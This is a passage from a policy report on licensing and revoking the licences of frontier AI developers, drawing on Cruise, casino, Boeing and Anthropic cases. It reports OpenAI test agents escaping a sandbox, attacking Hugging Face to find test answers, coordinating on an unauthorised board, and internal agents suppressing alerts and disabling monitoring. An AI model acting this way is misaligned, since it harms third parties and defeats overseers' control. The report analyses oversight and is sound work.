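Officials from California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which had issued Cruise's permits, met the company the next day. According to the California DMV's *Order of Suspension* (2023), the video they saw ended when the car first stopped, and Cruise did not tell them that the car had moved again. The DMV learned of the second movement from another government agency. It asked for the full video and received it on 13 October. On 24 October, it suspended Cruise's permit to carry passengers on the grounds that the cars were not safe and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. In a second order, the California DMV (2023)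 suspended the company's permit to test cars without drivers. Both orders took effect immediately, and requesting a hearing would not have delayed them.

Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate and published its findings. The firm found that more than 100 employees knew about the dragging before the company briefed officials. Cruise's staff had planned to play the whole video and wait for questions, but internet problems probably kept officials in three meetings from seeing it properly. The firm did not find that anyone had meant to deceive regulators, but it did find an "us versus them" attitude towards regulators.

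Cruise also had to report the crash to NHTSA, the federal road safety agency. Its report arrived the next day but left out the dragging. The company later admitted that the report was false and agreed to pay a $500,000 fine, according to *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Northern District of California. Yet Cruise had given NHTSA the full video on the same day as the report, ten days before the DMV received it, so the two regulators had different evidence about the same crash.

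### The Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well two of its models could hack. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, and the other, which did most of the damage, was a research model it never intended to release. OpenAI had turned off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability, and ran the models in an environment that was supposed to be isolated from the internet.

Many copies of the models worked as agents, carrying out tasks on their own. They escaped through Artifactory, a service that OpenAI provided so they could install software. They then broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data, to look for the answers to their test. About 1,200 agents used an unauthorised message board and about 700 attacked Hugging Face, according to Redwood Research, which studied the incident with METR.

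The technical report by OpenAI gives the dates:

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Who knew |
|---|---|---|
| By 26 May | Agents in training reach the internet through Artifactory | An internal OpenAI team sees some forbidden internet access around this time |
| 27 June | A security tool raises an alert | Responders trace it to a hacking test and advise that the test need not stop |
| 5 July | OpenAI finds that someone has taken control of Artifactory | Security staff know, but their leaders do not grasp the importance of the message board |
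| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its hacking tests | OpenAI |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face | Hugging Face detects an attacker but does not know who it is |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the breach | The public, though not that OpenAI's agents were responsible |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds the connection after a new alert the day before | OpenAI and Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces its role | The public |

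Eight weeks passed between the first successful escape and the public announcement, and California's frontier AI law did not shorten that delay. At a legislative hearing on 10 August, a state official said the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to the news site Mission Local. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* explains that the attack had not injured anyone or caused catastrophic harm, and that the law also excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running.

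Other incidents came out later. In September OpenAI disclosed that its agents had interacted unexpectedly with the websites of the US Securities and Exchange Commission and the Census Bureau, according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*. In its November lawsuit, California said the company had admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, more than it had made public (NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026)). OpenAI replied that the state was singling it out for a problem every major AI company has found.

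### Bills that stop at release

Many AI rules begin to apply when a company releases a model. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) found that the EU's AI Act, the California and New York laws and a 2025 federal bill leave gaps in the oversight of internal use. It traced these gaps to product regulation, which assumes that the danger comes from customers using the product.

Several bills before Congress would have missed OpenAI's research model because OpenAI did not plan to release it. The MONITOR Act and the American AI Security Act both provide for a review before release. *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes a bill by Senator Mark Warner that would set up testing before deployment and a voluntary incident-reporting system. The AI Kill Switch Act would probably have missed the attack too, because the attack began in a test.

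The FRONTIER Act and the SAFE AI Act would cover the model, because both extend to internal use. But the intrusion happened during a test of the model's abilities, which a careful company would run before using a model widely. A review required only before internal use could come too late, so the law should also cover how a developer trains and tests its models.

### Notices of change and incident reports

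A regulator can require a company to report changes, as the Department of Transportation does with airlines. A reporting rule would have added little at Silicon Valley Bank, whose growth was obvious from its accounts. It would not have helped with Cruise, because the crash exposed a fault in software its cars were already using.

A regulator could have learned of OpenAI's research model before July if the law had required notice of the right kind of change. The model was about the same size as GPT-5.6 Sol, but OpenAI had trained it to be more persistent and to work better with other agents, and those abilities mattered in the attack. A rule based on training compute might not have required a notice, while a rule based on important new abilities would have relied on OpenAI to recognise them.

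Incident reports are more useful when something has already gone wrong. A company can meet the reporting deadline and still omit the most important fact, as Cruise did, although the omission gave prosecutors a case. Silicon Valley Bank had no single incident to report before depositors fled. Supervisors knew that it had repeatedly failed its own tests of whether it could survive a wave of withdrawals, but they treated the failures as an operational matter.

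A broader definition of an incident could have required OpenAI to report before the attack on Hugging Face. If California had required a report within 15 days whenever an agent reached the internet without permission, and the deadline had run from 26 May, the report would have been due on 10 June, a month before the attack. In September Governor Newsom asked state agencies how to extend the law to "a range of loss-of-control incidents", according to CalMatters. OpenAI has also asked for a stronger law, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

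Even a good definition works only if employees pass information on within the company. The employees who saw the forbidden access in May may not have been responsible for reporting it, and those leading incident response in July did not understand its importance. A law could require each developer to name one person to receive every such observation, and could start the deadline when any employee makes one.

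### Employees who speak up

Any of the hundred or more Cruise employees who knew about the dragging could have told the DMV the same day. At OpenAI, a member of the team that noticed the internet access in May could have warned a regulator six weeks before the attack. An employee of Silicon Valley Bank could have told a regulator that in April 2022 managers responded to a breach of the bank's risk limits by changing its model's assumptions instead of reducing the risk.

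Whistleblowers can report what managers want to hide, but only if they realise that what they have seen matters. OpenAI's own responders did not think the June alert was serious enough to stop the test. Whistleblowers may also be easy to identify. Only a small number of people at OpenAI used the research model, so a complaint about it could have come only from one of them. California accuses OpenAI of discouraging employees from speaking up about safety, according to NPR, though no court has ruled on this.

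California's law gives whistleblowers some protection. The federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act has been in committee since May 2025, and Broadband Breakfast reported in late November that the committee had not held a session to amend and vote on it.

### Scheduled audits

An audit examines a company at one time, which the company usually knows in advance. In OpenAI's case, the attack on Hugging Face came 46 days after the first successful escape. An annual audit on a random date would have had about a one in eight chance of falling in that period. An earlier audit might have found that the agents shared a password they could misuse, but only if the auditors had thought to look.

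The Cruise case is more encouraging, because an auditor could have discovered beforehand that Cruise had no reliable process for telling regulators everything it knew about a crash, though no annual audit would have caught a single misleading meeting. Examiners at Silicon Valley Bank found the interest rate problem three years in a row, so more audits would probably not have saved the bank.

Auditors also need to choose what they examine. METR and Redwood Research investigated the Hugging Face attack because OpenAI let them. METR took no payment for the work, but it concentrated on 7 to 13 July and did not cover OpenAI's own investigation or the earlier incidents in training (METR, 2026). It could not establish why the warning in May had led to so little. A regulator's auditors should be able to extend an investigation without the company's consent.

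California's new laws do not solve this problem. They regulate who may audit AI systems but do not require developers to have an audit, according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*. Newsom's September order raises the possibility of going further by placing verifiers inside frontier companies.

### Evaluators inside the company

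*The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, written by Wills and published by the research organisation GovAI, argues most fully for permanent access. Under its proposal, a law would forbid certain activities, such as training a model above a set amount of compute, unless the developer accepted supervision. Officials could then read internal documents, attend meetings and question employees at any level. They would learn of new abilities before the developer announced them, and see how it used its own models. They could give informal advice, delay a release or, in an extreme case, revoke a licence.

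Wills recognises that so much discretion can lead to arbitrary decisions, and that officials may become too friendly with companies that can offer them much higher salaries. *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers*, the full version of the argument, would allow supervision only where no other kind of regulation would work.

The officials would not necessarily need to work at the company's offices. *Dedicated continuous supervision of AI companies* notes that British bank supervisors mostly work from their own offices, and that the essentials are constant access and a team that knows the company well. In 2014 the Federal Reserve assigned 15 to 20 people to each of the eight largest bank holding companies. At that rate, five to ten frontier developers would need between 75 and 200 supervisors.

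Such a team could have learned about the dragging when Cruise's staff did. At OpenAI, it could have seen the 27 June alert and asked why the test was continuing. It might have accepted the responders' answer, since they were specialists too. It would have had less excuse on 7 July, when OpenAI restarted hacking tests two days after finding that someone had taken control of one of its servers.

Silicon Valley Bank is the main evidence against expecting too much of dedicated supervisors. It had its own team of 20, who found many of the problems but did not force the bank to fix them in time. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) makes the same point about a Swiss bank: "Credit Suisse fell with a supervisor inside it". Evaluators inside an AI company therefore need either the power to stop a test or a quick way to reach an official who has it.

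They would also depend on the company's monitoring, which may fail. California says in its lawsuit that OpenAI reported in October that agents it used internally had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). An evaluator who looked only at the company's alerts could miss such an agent. Evaluators would need records that the agents cannot alter, and permission to run surprise tests.

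### Measuring how much of the work AI does

Some changes do not produce an incident. A developer might gradually let its models take over designing their successors, until the pace of progress had doubled and few people were checking the work. In August, Representatives George Whitesides, a Democrat, and Pat Harrigan, a Republican, introduced the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act to make this change visible.

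A bill introduced by Rep. George Whitesides would have the testing centre CAISI track how well AI systems can carry out AI research on their own, and test this ability before models are deployed. According to his office's *Rep. Whitesides Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Reduce the Risk of Superintelligent AI*, federal evaluators could also ask developers for internal figures on AI-driven development, including estimates of how much work AI completes without human review, and for an explanation of how they made those estimates.

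If a developer reported that its AI completed 20 percent of code changes without human review in March and 60 percent in June, a regulator would have good reason to bring forward its next review, even if no test score had changed much. How the developer calculates the figure matters as much as the figure itself, because one company may count an engineer's five-second approval of a thousand lines of code as human review and another may not.

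The sponsors cite the Hugging Face attack as a reason for the bill, but these measurements would probably not have revealed it. The share of research done by AI does not show whether the AI stays inside its test environment. Authority to request figures is also weaker than a duty on companies to supply them. The bill would be most useful for deciding how often to examine a developer, if paired with a separate duty to report incidents.

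### When honesty can cost the licence

A company that could lose its licence over a problem it reports may prefer to say nothing, or to avoid writing down what it finds. A harsh continuing test could then leave the regulator knowing less than it would without one.

Whether a company gains by hiding a problem depends on three probabilities: the chance *r* of losing its licence if it reports the problem, the chance *d* that the regulator discovers the problem if the company hides it, and the chance *s* of losing the licence after such a discovery. A company that cared only about its licence would report the problem if *r* < *d* × *s*. The value of the licence does not affect this comparison because it multiplies both sides.

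If a company has a 5 percent risk of losing its licence when it reports a problem and an 80 percent risk when it is caught hiding one, reporting is the better choice as long as the chance of being caught is above about 6 percent. If the risk from reporting rises to 20 percent, the chance of being caught has to exceed 25 percent. A regulator can therefore encourage honesty by being more lenient with companies that report problems, punishing concealment more severely or getting better at finding hidden problems.

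A developer may stay silent to avoid a lawsuit as well as to protect its licence. OpenAI needed no licence when it announced its role in the attack, but California later used the company's disclosures in its lawsuit. The suit may be justified, but other developers could conclude that it is safer to say less. In July, only OpenAI and Anthropic had publicly disclosed that their models had escaped from tests, and KQED noted that other companies might have had such incidents without disclosing them. Meta disclosed some soon afterwards.

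Supporters of supervision answer that companies gain from cooperating. Wills expects companies that share information openly to receive lighter oversight, and *Dedicated continuous supervision of AI companies* adds that officials who suspect a company of holding back will investigate it more deeply, which will burden the company more. The threat of deeper investigation works only if officials have some reason to be suspicious. Both incentives appeared in the Cruise case, where the DMV treated the company's silence as a separate ground for suspension and prosecutors gave it credit for cooperating later.

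Another answer is to protect certain reports from penalties. American pilots can tell NASA about their own mistakes, and the FAA generally does not penalise them for an unintentional violation that they report within ten days. But the protection does not cover an accident, or a mistake that shows the pilot is not competent to fly. A similar rule would be difficult to apply to AI developers, because losing control of a model is evidence about whether the company is competent.

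A workable compromise might be for the regulator to promise that a prompt and complete report of a near miss will not, by itself, lead to revocation. The regulator could still restrict the model involved, and could revoke the licence if the company had hidden earlier incidents or failed to correct the problem. The promise would lower *r* and still let the regulator deal with the danger. It should not cover incidents that have already harmed outsiders, since the victims may report those anyway, as Hugging Face did.

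### Counting what nobody reports

The objection would be easier to judge if regulators knew what share of incidents companies report. Biologists have a similar problem when they estimate how many fish live in a lake. They catch some fish, mark and release them, then count the marked fish in a second catch.

A regulator could estimate what share of incidents a developer reports by comparing its reports with incidents that evaluators found separately in its records. If the developer reported 50 incidents, the evaluators found 40 and 20 were on both lists, the estimated total would be 50 × 40 ÷ 20, or 100, so the developer would have reported about half. The estimated total would be too low if both lists tended to include the same obvious incidents, but repeating the estimate every few months could still show whether reporting was getting better or worse.

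The regulator could then compare the estimated share of incidents that other developers reported before and after it first suspended a licence. If the share fell from, say, 80 percent to 40 percent, the objection would be right, and the regulator would need stronger protection for honest reports. If the share stayed the same or rose, fear of losing a licence would be a weak argument against a continuing test.

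The May warning at OpenAI could also help settle which source of information works best. If the employees who saw it kept quiet because they feared for their jobs, whistleblower protection would be the most important reform. If they told a manager who did nothing, a duty to report near misses would matter more. If nobody understood what the agents were doing, neither reform would have been enough, and a regulator would have needed its own experts inside the company. California's lawsuit may eventually produce the documents needed to answer this.

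## Does revocation work against a firm that many depend on?

Even if a regulator learns in time that an AI developer is unfit, it may hesitate to revoke the company's licence because hospitals, banks and government offices rely on its models. When the FCA cancelled the permission of Compensate Yourself, a company with one director, it disrupted hardly anyone else. The same power may be much weaker against a company whose closure would hurt millions of people.

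### The enforcement pyramid

*The Benign Big Gun* (Ayres and Braithwaite, 1992) arranges a regulator's sanctions in a pyramid. Most enforcement happens at the wide base, where officials try to persuade companies to comply. If persuasion fails, they send a warning letter, then seek a fine, prosecute, suspend the licence and finally revoke it. When a company starts to cooperate, they become lenient again.

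The threat of revocation at the top of the pyramid is meant to make persuasion work at the base. A company has good reason to agree to a polite request if it knows that refusing will lead, step by step, to the loss of its licence. Ayres and Braithwaite therefore expected regulators with the most severe final sanction to need it least. Revocation is also needed for owners who would rather go out of business than obey an official, because fines will not stop them.

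A regulator whose only penalty is revoking a licence may be able to do very little. Taking a television station off the air is so drastic that Ayres and Braithwaite call it "politically impossible and morally unacceptable" for all but the most extraordinary offences. The station's managers know this, so they can commit ordinary offences without much risk.

The evidence for the theory is suggestive. A study of 96 Australian agencies identified a group that had enormous powers, such as revoking broadcasting licences or stopping production on oil rigs, but hardly ever used them. The data could not show whether companies behaved well because of those powers or whether the agencies were timid. On his website, Braithwaite lists later research that he sees as supporting the theory, including a 2016 systematic review of corporate crime deterrence.

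Some invented figures show why the middle of the pyramid matters. Suppose a casino can gain A$20 million by ignoring money laundering, and losing its licence would cost it A$2 billion. If its managers think the chance of losing the licence is above 1 percent, the expected loss exceeds the gain. If they are sure the state would never close the casino, only a fine can deter them. A maximum fine of A$1 million would not, but one of A$100 million would if they thought the chance of paying it in full was above 20 percent.

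Those two maximum fines come from the Australian state of Victoria, which raised its limit from the first to the second in 2022, according to *Crown Casino*, a page by the state's gambling regulator, the VGCCC. Victoria did so after discovering how badly its only casino had behaved.

### Crown

In February 2021 an inquiry in New South Wales found a company in the Crown group unsuitable to run a new casino in Sydney, partly because criminals had laundered money through Crown's casinos in Melbourne and Perth. Victoria then set up a royal commission on Crown Melbourne. The commission found that the company had helped or ignored money launderers, underpaid its taxes, encouraged customers to gamble beyond their means and given the regulator false information.

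The royal commission (RCCOL) thought unsuitability was the only possible finding, but deciding what to do about it was harder. It explained in its overview that protecting the integrity of the licensing system meant cancelling an unsuitable company's licence, but that cancellation could damage the state's economy and harm innocent people.

While the commission was holding hearings, Crown's lawyers wrote to the responsible minister that losing the licence could put the company in default on its loans and threaten the jobs of more than 11,000 employees. RCCOL's *The path to suitability* (2021) called these claims overstated, because the casino was so profitable that somebody would buy it and most of the staff would probably keep their jobs. But the commission accepted that the casino might close for some time, which would hurt nearby hotels, restaurants and shops already weakened by the pandemic.

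The commission recommended against immediate cancellation, partly to avoid this harm but mainly because it believed Crown could reform. It proposed a special manager, who would have all the rights of a director except a vote and could order the board to do something or stop doing it. The special manager could also attend any management meeting and read confidential documents, and Crown would pay the costs. Victoria adopted the idea and appointed the barrister Stephen O'Bryan from 1 January 2022.

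After two years, the law would automatically cancel Crown's licence unless the regulator was "clearly satisfied" that Crown was suitable and that keeping the licence was in the public interest. Doubt would therefore count against Crown, as it does against a company whose licence expires. The regulator also prepared for another operator to take over the casino if Crown failed, and made Crown pay for the preparations. This made the threat much more believable, because the casino could have stayed open without Crown.

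In March 2024 the regulator, the VGCCC, decided that Crown was suitable. Its *Decision and Reasons for Decision* (2024) says that Crown at first responded badly to disciplinary action but later cooperated. By then Crown Melbourne had a new board and a new owner, the investment firm Blackstone. It had paid A$250 million in fines to the regulator, and a court had imposed a further A$450 million penalty on the Melbourne and Perth casinos. These changes happened together, so nobody can say how much of the improvement came from the threat to the licence.

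The Crown case provides less evidence about whether other companies will behave better. The royal commission cited an English appeal from 1982, in which three gaming companies had lost their licences and then acquired new owners. The judges warned that letting owners run a casino disgracefully, make a great deal of money and then sell it with its licence intact would "seriously devalue the sanction of cancellation". Crown's old shareholders sold in a takeover worth billions of dollars. The penalties probably lowered the price, but the people who had profited from the misconduct did not lose everything.

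### The Star

New South Wales used a harsher remedy against The Star, Sydney's other large casino company. On 17 October 2022 the state suspended the company's licence indefinitely. The regulator appointed a manager, Nick Weeks, to keep the casino running, so gambling never stopped. It also fined the company A$100 million.

Two years later a second inquiry found further serious failings, including fraud against the casino and false records of checks on gamblers' welfare. It also found messages in which former executives talked of getting "ready for war" with the regulator. The regulator fined the company another A$15 million and left the suspension in place. In *Chips down, shares up as Star fined, suspension remains*, Gramenz reports that chief commissioner Philip Crawford said "There's no coming back if you take the licence away" and that the aim was to protect employment in a group with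 more than 9,000 staff.

The state has since kept extending the manager's term. Evans (2026) reports in *Star Entertainment’s Sydney casino licence suspension extended until 2027* that the term now runs to 30 June 2027 because the regulator still has doubts about the company's governance, leadership and culture. By then the casino will have stayed open for more than four and a half years with its licence suspended.

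In Queensland, the government ordered a 90-day suspension of The Star's Gold Coast licence but has never let it begin. After earlier delays, the suspension was due to start on 20 December 2024, but the government postponed it to March 2025 (Queensland Government, 2024), then to September 2025, and then to September 2026. Mamudi (2026) reports a further deferral to March 2027, and after so many delays the company has little reason to fear the new deadline.

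The Star's finances make the comparison with Crown less clear. The Queensland Government (2025) said Weeks had reported that progress in Queensland was slow because of the company's financial troubles. The Star came close to collapse before the American casino company Bally's rescued it in April 2025, whereas Crown had a rich new owner, Blackstone, whose money helped. Crown's fixed deadline may also have helped.

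A court later fined The Star more than the company had said it could survive. Australia's financial crime agency, AUSTRAC, sought A$400 million for money-laundering failures, and The Star argued that anything above A$100 million would force it into liquidation. Otago Daily Times' *Aussie casino given monster fine for money-laundering breaches* reports that in October 2026 the judge chose A$260 million, about a third of the company's market value, payable in four instalments over 19 months. Within days The Star said it was still a going concern. *The Star Pays First AUSTRAC Penalty Instalments, Lender Consents* (Tupikova, 2026) reports that its casinos had paid the first instalments by 25 November, with their lender's consent.

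The company could still fail before it pays the rest. But in both casino cases, managers who wanted to avoid a sanction predicted a disaster, and officials or later events gave good reason to doubt them. A regulator of AI developers should expect similar predictions and, before it has to decide, should find out for itself how much harm a closure would do.

### Boeing

In January 2024 a panel blew off a nearly new Boeing 737 MAX 9 in flight because four key bolts were missing. Boeing is one of two companies that make most of the world's large passenger jets, so ending its permission to build them would have left airlines with almost no other supplier. The FAA instead limited Boeing's production of the 737 MAX to 38 planes a month. Boeing had faced no formal limit before that, according to FTN News' *Boeing raises 737 Max output to 47 aircraft a month*.

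The cap put pressure on Boeing because customers pay most of a plane's price on delivery, according to Shepardson and Catchpole of Reuters. To earn more, Boeing had to convince the FAA that it could build more planes safely. In October 2025, after reviewing the production lines, the FAA raised the limit to 42 (Yamat and Funk, 2025). In May 2026 it supported a rise to 47, the second increase since the cap began, according to AviationPros. Boeing had tested its system at that rate before the FAA's final review, and hopes to reach 52 and later 63.

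It is unclear whether a fixed cap still exists. AirInsight's *737 MAX* says the FAA replaced it in March 2026 with oversight based on Boeing's performance, but the reports from May still describe an increase that needed the FAA's agreement. Either way, Boeing has had to justify its growth in stages.

Under the cap, airlines could keep flying the planes they already had and Boeing could keep its factories open, but airlines waiting for new planes were harmed. The cap hurt Boeing less than a limit of 38 planes a month normally would, because quality problems and a strike kept production below that level for much of 2024. It was a more credible threat than closing Boeing, because the FAA was clearly willing to use it, but how well it deters other manufacturers is unknown.

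### Remedies short of revocation

These cases suggest several sanctions that a regulator could use against an AI developer without cutting off its customers.

**A halt to new training** is the closest equivalent of the Boeing cap. The developer could keep selling its current models, so its customers would lose nothing at first, but it could not train a stronger one until it had fixed the problem. A milder version would limit the computing power the developer used for research. Rivals would keep improving their models during the halt, which would give the developer a strong reason to cooperate.

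Such an order might work better for AI than for casinos. In the running example, the public uses the January model and only employees use the more dangerous May model, so the regulator could ban the May model and stop work on its successor without closing any customer's account. This advantage disappears once the company releases the May model and people come to rely on it.

**The loss of one permission.** The FAA approves an aircraft's design separately from a company's right to manufacture it. Boeing went on building other versions of the 737 MAX during the almost ten years the FAA spent reviewing the smaller MAX-7, which it approved in August 2026 (FAA (2026)). A licensing law could likewise give a developer separate permissions to train models, use them internally, sell access to them and publish their weights. A company that let its agents escape from a test might lose the right to run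 hacking tests but keep the right to sell a writing assistant.

Without separate permissions, even a temporary suspension can be too drastic for most cases. Britain's Gambling Commission says in its *Licensing, Compliance and Enforcement Policy* that it can suspend a licence during a review if it suspects the holder is unsuitable, but that it does so only when it reasonably believes nothing else will deal with the problem while it investigates.

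A special manager appointed to an AI company could read its internal test results, attend meetings about new models and forbid a training run. Unlike evaluators who might work inside the company as observers, the manager could give orders to the board.

Few candidates would be suitable. O'Bryan could learn how Crown stopped money laundering and check whether staff followed the rules. A manager at an AI developer would need to judge whether a test could detect deception, which even specialists disagree about. The manager would therefore need a technical team, probably recruited from the company's competitors, and strict rules to stop its members from taking secrets back to those competitors.

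**A planned transfer of customers.** When a bank fails, authorities can often move its depositors to another bank over a weekend. Moving an AI developer's customers would take longer, because a different model may respond differently to the same instructions. A hospital that used one model to summarise patients' records would have to test the replacement before switching.

The other developers would also need enough chips to take on the work. Suppose the closed company handles 30 percent of the country's AI work and its rivals can each expand by 10 percent. They could absorb only 7 of the 30 points, leaving more than three quarters of the work without a provider. The regulator could solve this by letting the rivals take over the closed company's data centres along with its customers. Or a manager could keep the old model running on the same machines for a few months, as Weeks has kept The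 Star's gaming tables running.

A plan for transferring a firm's services to another supplier has to be ready before the regulator revokes its licence. Victoria's regulator spent part of Crown's two years of probation preparing for a new operator. An AI law could require each developer to write this plan when it applies for its licence, and require large customers such as hospitals to keep a tested second supplier. These measures would be useful even if the regulator never revoked a licence, because bankruptcy or a cyberattack can also interrupt a developer's services.

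### What revocation can reach

A regulator that revokes a licence may want to end a service, prevent the development of stronger models, or keep existing models out of the wrong hands, and each aim needs a separate order.

| Order | What it stops | What could continue |
|---|---|---|
| End the service | Customers' use of the model through the company | Employees' use of the model, and training of the next one |
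| Halt development | Training of stronger models | Use of existing models, including dangerous ones |
| Secure the weights | Theft, sale or copying of the models the company still holds | Use of copies that have already left the company |

None of these orders can recall weights that a developer has published, so people who have downloaded them can keep using the model after the developer loses its licence. A regulator can still stop the developer from publishing its next model, but for published weights the decision before release matters far more than any later one.

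Foreign developers are also largely out of reach. A country can ban its own companies from buying services from an unlicensed foreign developer, and large companies would mostly obey. But the country would struggle to stop individuals from downloading a foreign model's weights.

The available substitutes are good. The AI researcher Sebastian Raschka calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) that the best downloadable model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best closed models on sale. The best American downloadable model, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind. He based these estimates on general benchmark scores, so the gap in a particular dangerous capability, such as designing a virus, could be longer or shorter.

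Slow procedures are almost useless for keeping an ability away from the public when downloadable models are only three months behind. The FCA took 20 months after a guilty plea to cancel one small company's permission. If an AI regulator took as long, people could probably download something as capable as the disputed model well before the case ended. An immediate restriction would gain a few months for software companies to fix flaws or a government to prepare.

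Revocation could still stop a dishonest company from building the next model, which nobody could yet download. It could also protect against accidents inside the company, such as agents escaping from a test, which do not depend on what outsiders can obtain.

Good substitutes also make revocation easier to use. If a hospital can switch to a downloadable model that is only three months behind its supplier's, closing the supplier does less harm, and the threat of revocation is more believable. But some customers would then move from a developer the regulator could supervise to a model it could not. The regulator would have to compare the risk of leaving an unfit developer in business with the risk from whatever its customers would use instead.

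### The weights of a failed company

A company that loses its licence still has its models. It may have to lay off its security staff just when thieves know it is in trouble. If it goes bankrupt, the person in charge of paying its debts will want to sell its most valuable property, which may be the weights of a model that the regulator judged too dangerous for the company to use.

American nuclear law addresses a similar problem by treating the dangerous material and the useful service separately. Under section 186 of the Atomic Energy Act, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission can immediately take back the nuclear material of a company whose licence it has revoked. Section 188 lets the Commission order that the plant be kept running if the public needs it, and requires fair compensation for the owner.

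An AI law could do the same, though weights are harder to control than uranium because inspectors can detect missing nuclear fuel by weighing it, but a thief can copy a model's weights and leave the original untouched. The regulator would need a list of every copy, including those held by cloud companies, before it announced a revocation. It could make this list a condition of the licence and require the developer to set aside enough money for a year of security.

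The regulator should generally order the company to move the model's weights to a custodian named in advance, perhaps a government laboratory, and cancel everyone else's access, rather than delete everything. Investigators may need the model to find out why an accident happened, and customers may need it until they have finished switching to another provider. The custodian would also be a target for thieves, so it would need security at least as good as the developer's.

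### Rehearsing a closure

Whether a developer is too important to lose its licence depends on how well its customers could work without it, which a government can measure. Once a year, each developer's largest customers could switch to their second supplier for a day and record which tasks failed. If hospitals and banks could do 95 percent of their usual work, the regulator could credibly threaten revocation. If they could do only half, it would have to rely on training halts and appointed managers until customers had better alternatives.

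Existing regulators could also check whether size protects companies. They could collect every case from the past 20 years in which they found a licence holder unfit, match large and small companies with similar failings, and compare how many lost their licences. If small companies lost theirs in 60 percent of cases and large ones in 5 percent, the threat of revocation would be mostly empty for large companies. Regulators could use the same records to check whether companies reformed faster under a fixed deadline, like Crown's, or an open-ended suspension, like The Star's. Australia will add to that evidence in 2027, when Queensland's postponed suspension falls due in March and the manager's term in Sydney ends in June.

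## Can the power to revoke be kept within the law?

A government that can switch off a widely used AI model may use that power too readily or too rarely. In June 2026 the US government cut off all users' access to Anthropic's two newest models in a single evening. It had no law for licensing AI, and President Trump had disclaimed any licensing requirement ten days earlier. The government did not publish its evidence, and no court ruled on whether the order was lawful.

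### From the executive order to the shutdown

Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June. Under the order, the National Security Agency would use classified tests of hacking ability to decide which models were "covered frontier models". Developers could then choose to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. That part of the order did not authorise "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". But the order left agencies' existing powers unchanged and gave companies no rights they could enforce in court.

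On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards against hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of approved organisations for defensive security work. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company, governments and private testers spent thousands of hours trying to defeat Fable 5's safeguards before the launch.

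Two days later Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told the White House that people could get past them. *Inside the whirlwind 24 hours* (Cai and Haslett, 2026) reports that senior officials then spent about a day trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model voluntarily. Amazon, an investor in Anthropic, had been responding to the administration's request for feedback, according to a person familiar with Amazon's discussions.

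At 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick. The letter required the company to get a licence before letting any foreign national use either model anywhere in the world, including its own foreign employees in the United States. The Atlantic Council, a think tank, says Anthropic reportedly had as little as 90 minutes to comply. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties if it did not, according to PYMNTS's *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI Models*. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone. Its older models stayed available.

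Lutnick relaxed the order in two steps. On 26 June he let organisations on an approved list, and Anthropic's foreign employees, use Mythos 5 without a licence. He kept the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). On 30 June he lifted the controls on both models, and Anthropic restored access to Fable 5 worldwide the next day.

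By then Anthropic had trained a new filter. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the filter blocks the reported bypass more than 99 percent of the time but also stops harmless requests more often. The company had also promised to look for security risks, report malicious activity and work with the government on future releases. According to Bove (2026), Lutnick said publicly that the government had made sure Fable had "alignment" with US interests. He reserved the right to bring the controls back if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its promises.

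### Three reasons for one order

Lutnick's stated reason in the letter was that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Officials emphasised other reasons in public. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, said a trusted partner had demonstrated a dangerous bypass and Anthropic had refused either to fix it or to withdraw the model. A senior official blamed the company's "recklessness", according to Lawrence's *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (2026).

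Anthropic replied that officials had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow bypass, which had revealed minor, known software flaws. In later tests, the company found that every model it tried, including much weaker ones, could reproduce the most serious result in Amazon's report. It also says that CAISI, the government's testing centre, examined Fable's old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extremely strong.

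Anthropic had an obvious interest in this conclusion, although more than 80 security executives also signed a letter calling the threat overstated. The government may have had evidence that it could not reveal. But each of the government's three reasons called for a different remedy. If foreign spies were the danger, Americans could have kept using the models. If the safeguards were too weak for any user, a rule about foreigners would not have solved the problem. If the company was reckless, its older models needed a review too.

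Anthropic was already fighting the Pentagon in court when the government issued the June order. In February and March the administration had designated the company a "supply chain risk" after Anthropic refused to let the military use its models for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the June order. Without a written explanation, outsiders could not tell how far the government was acting to protect the public or to punish an opponent.

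### Whether using a model is an export

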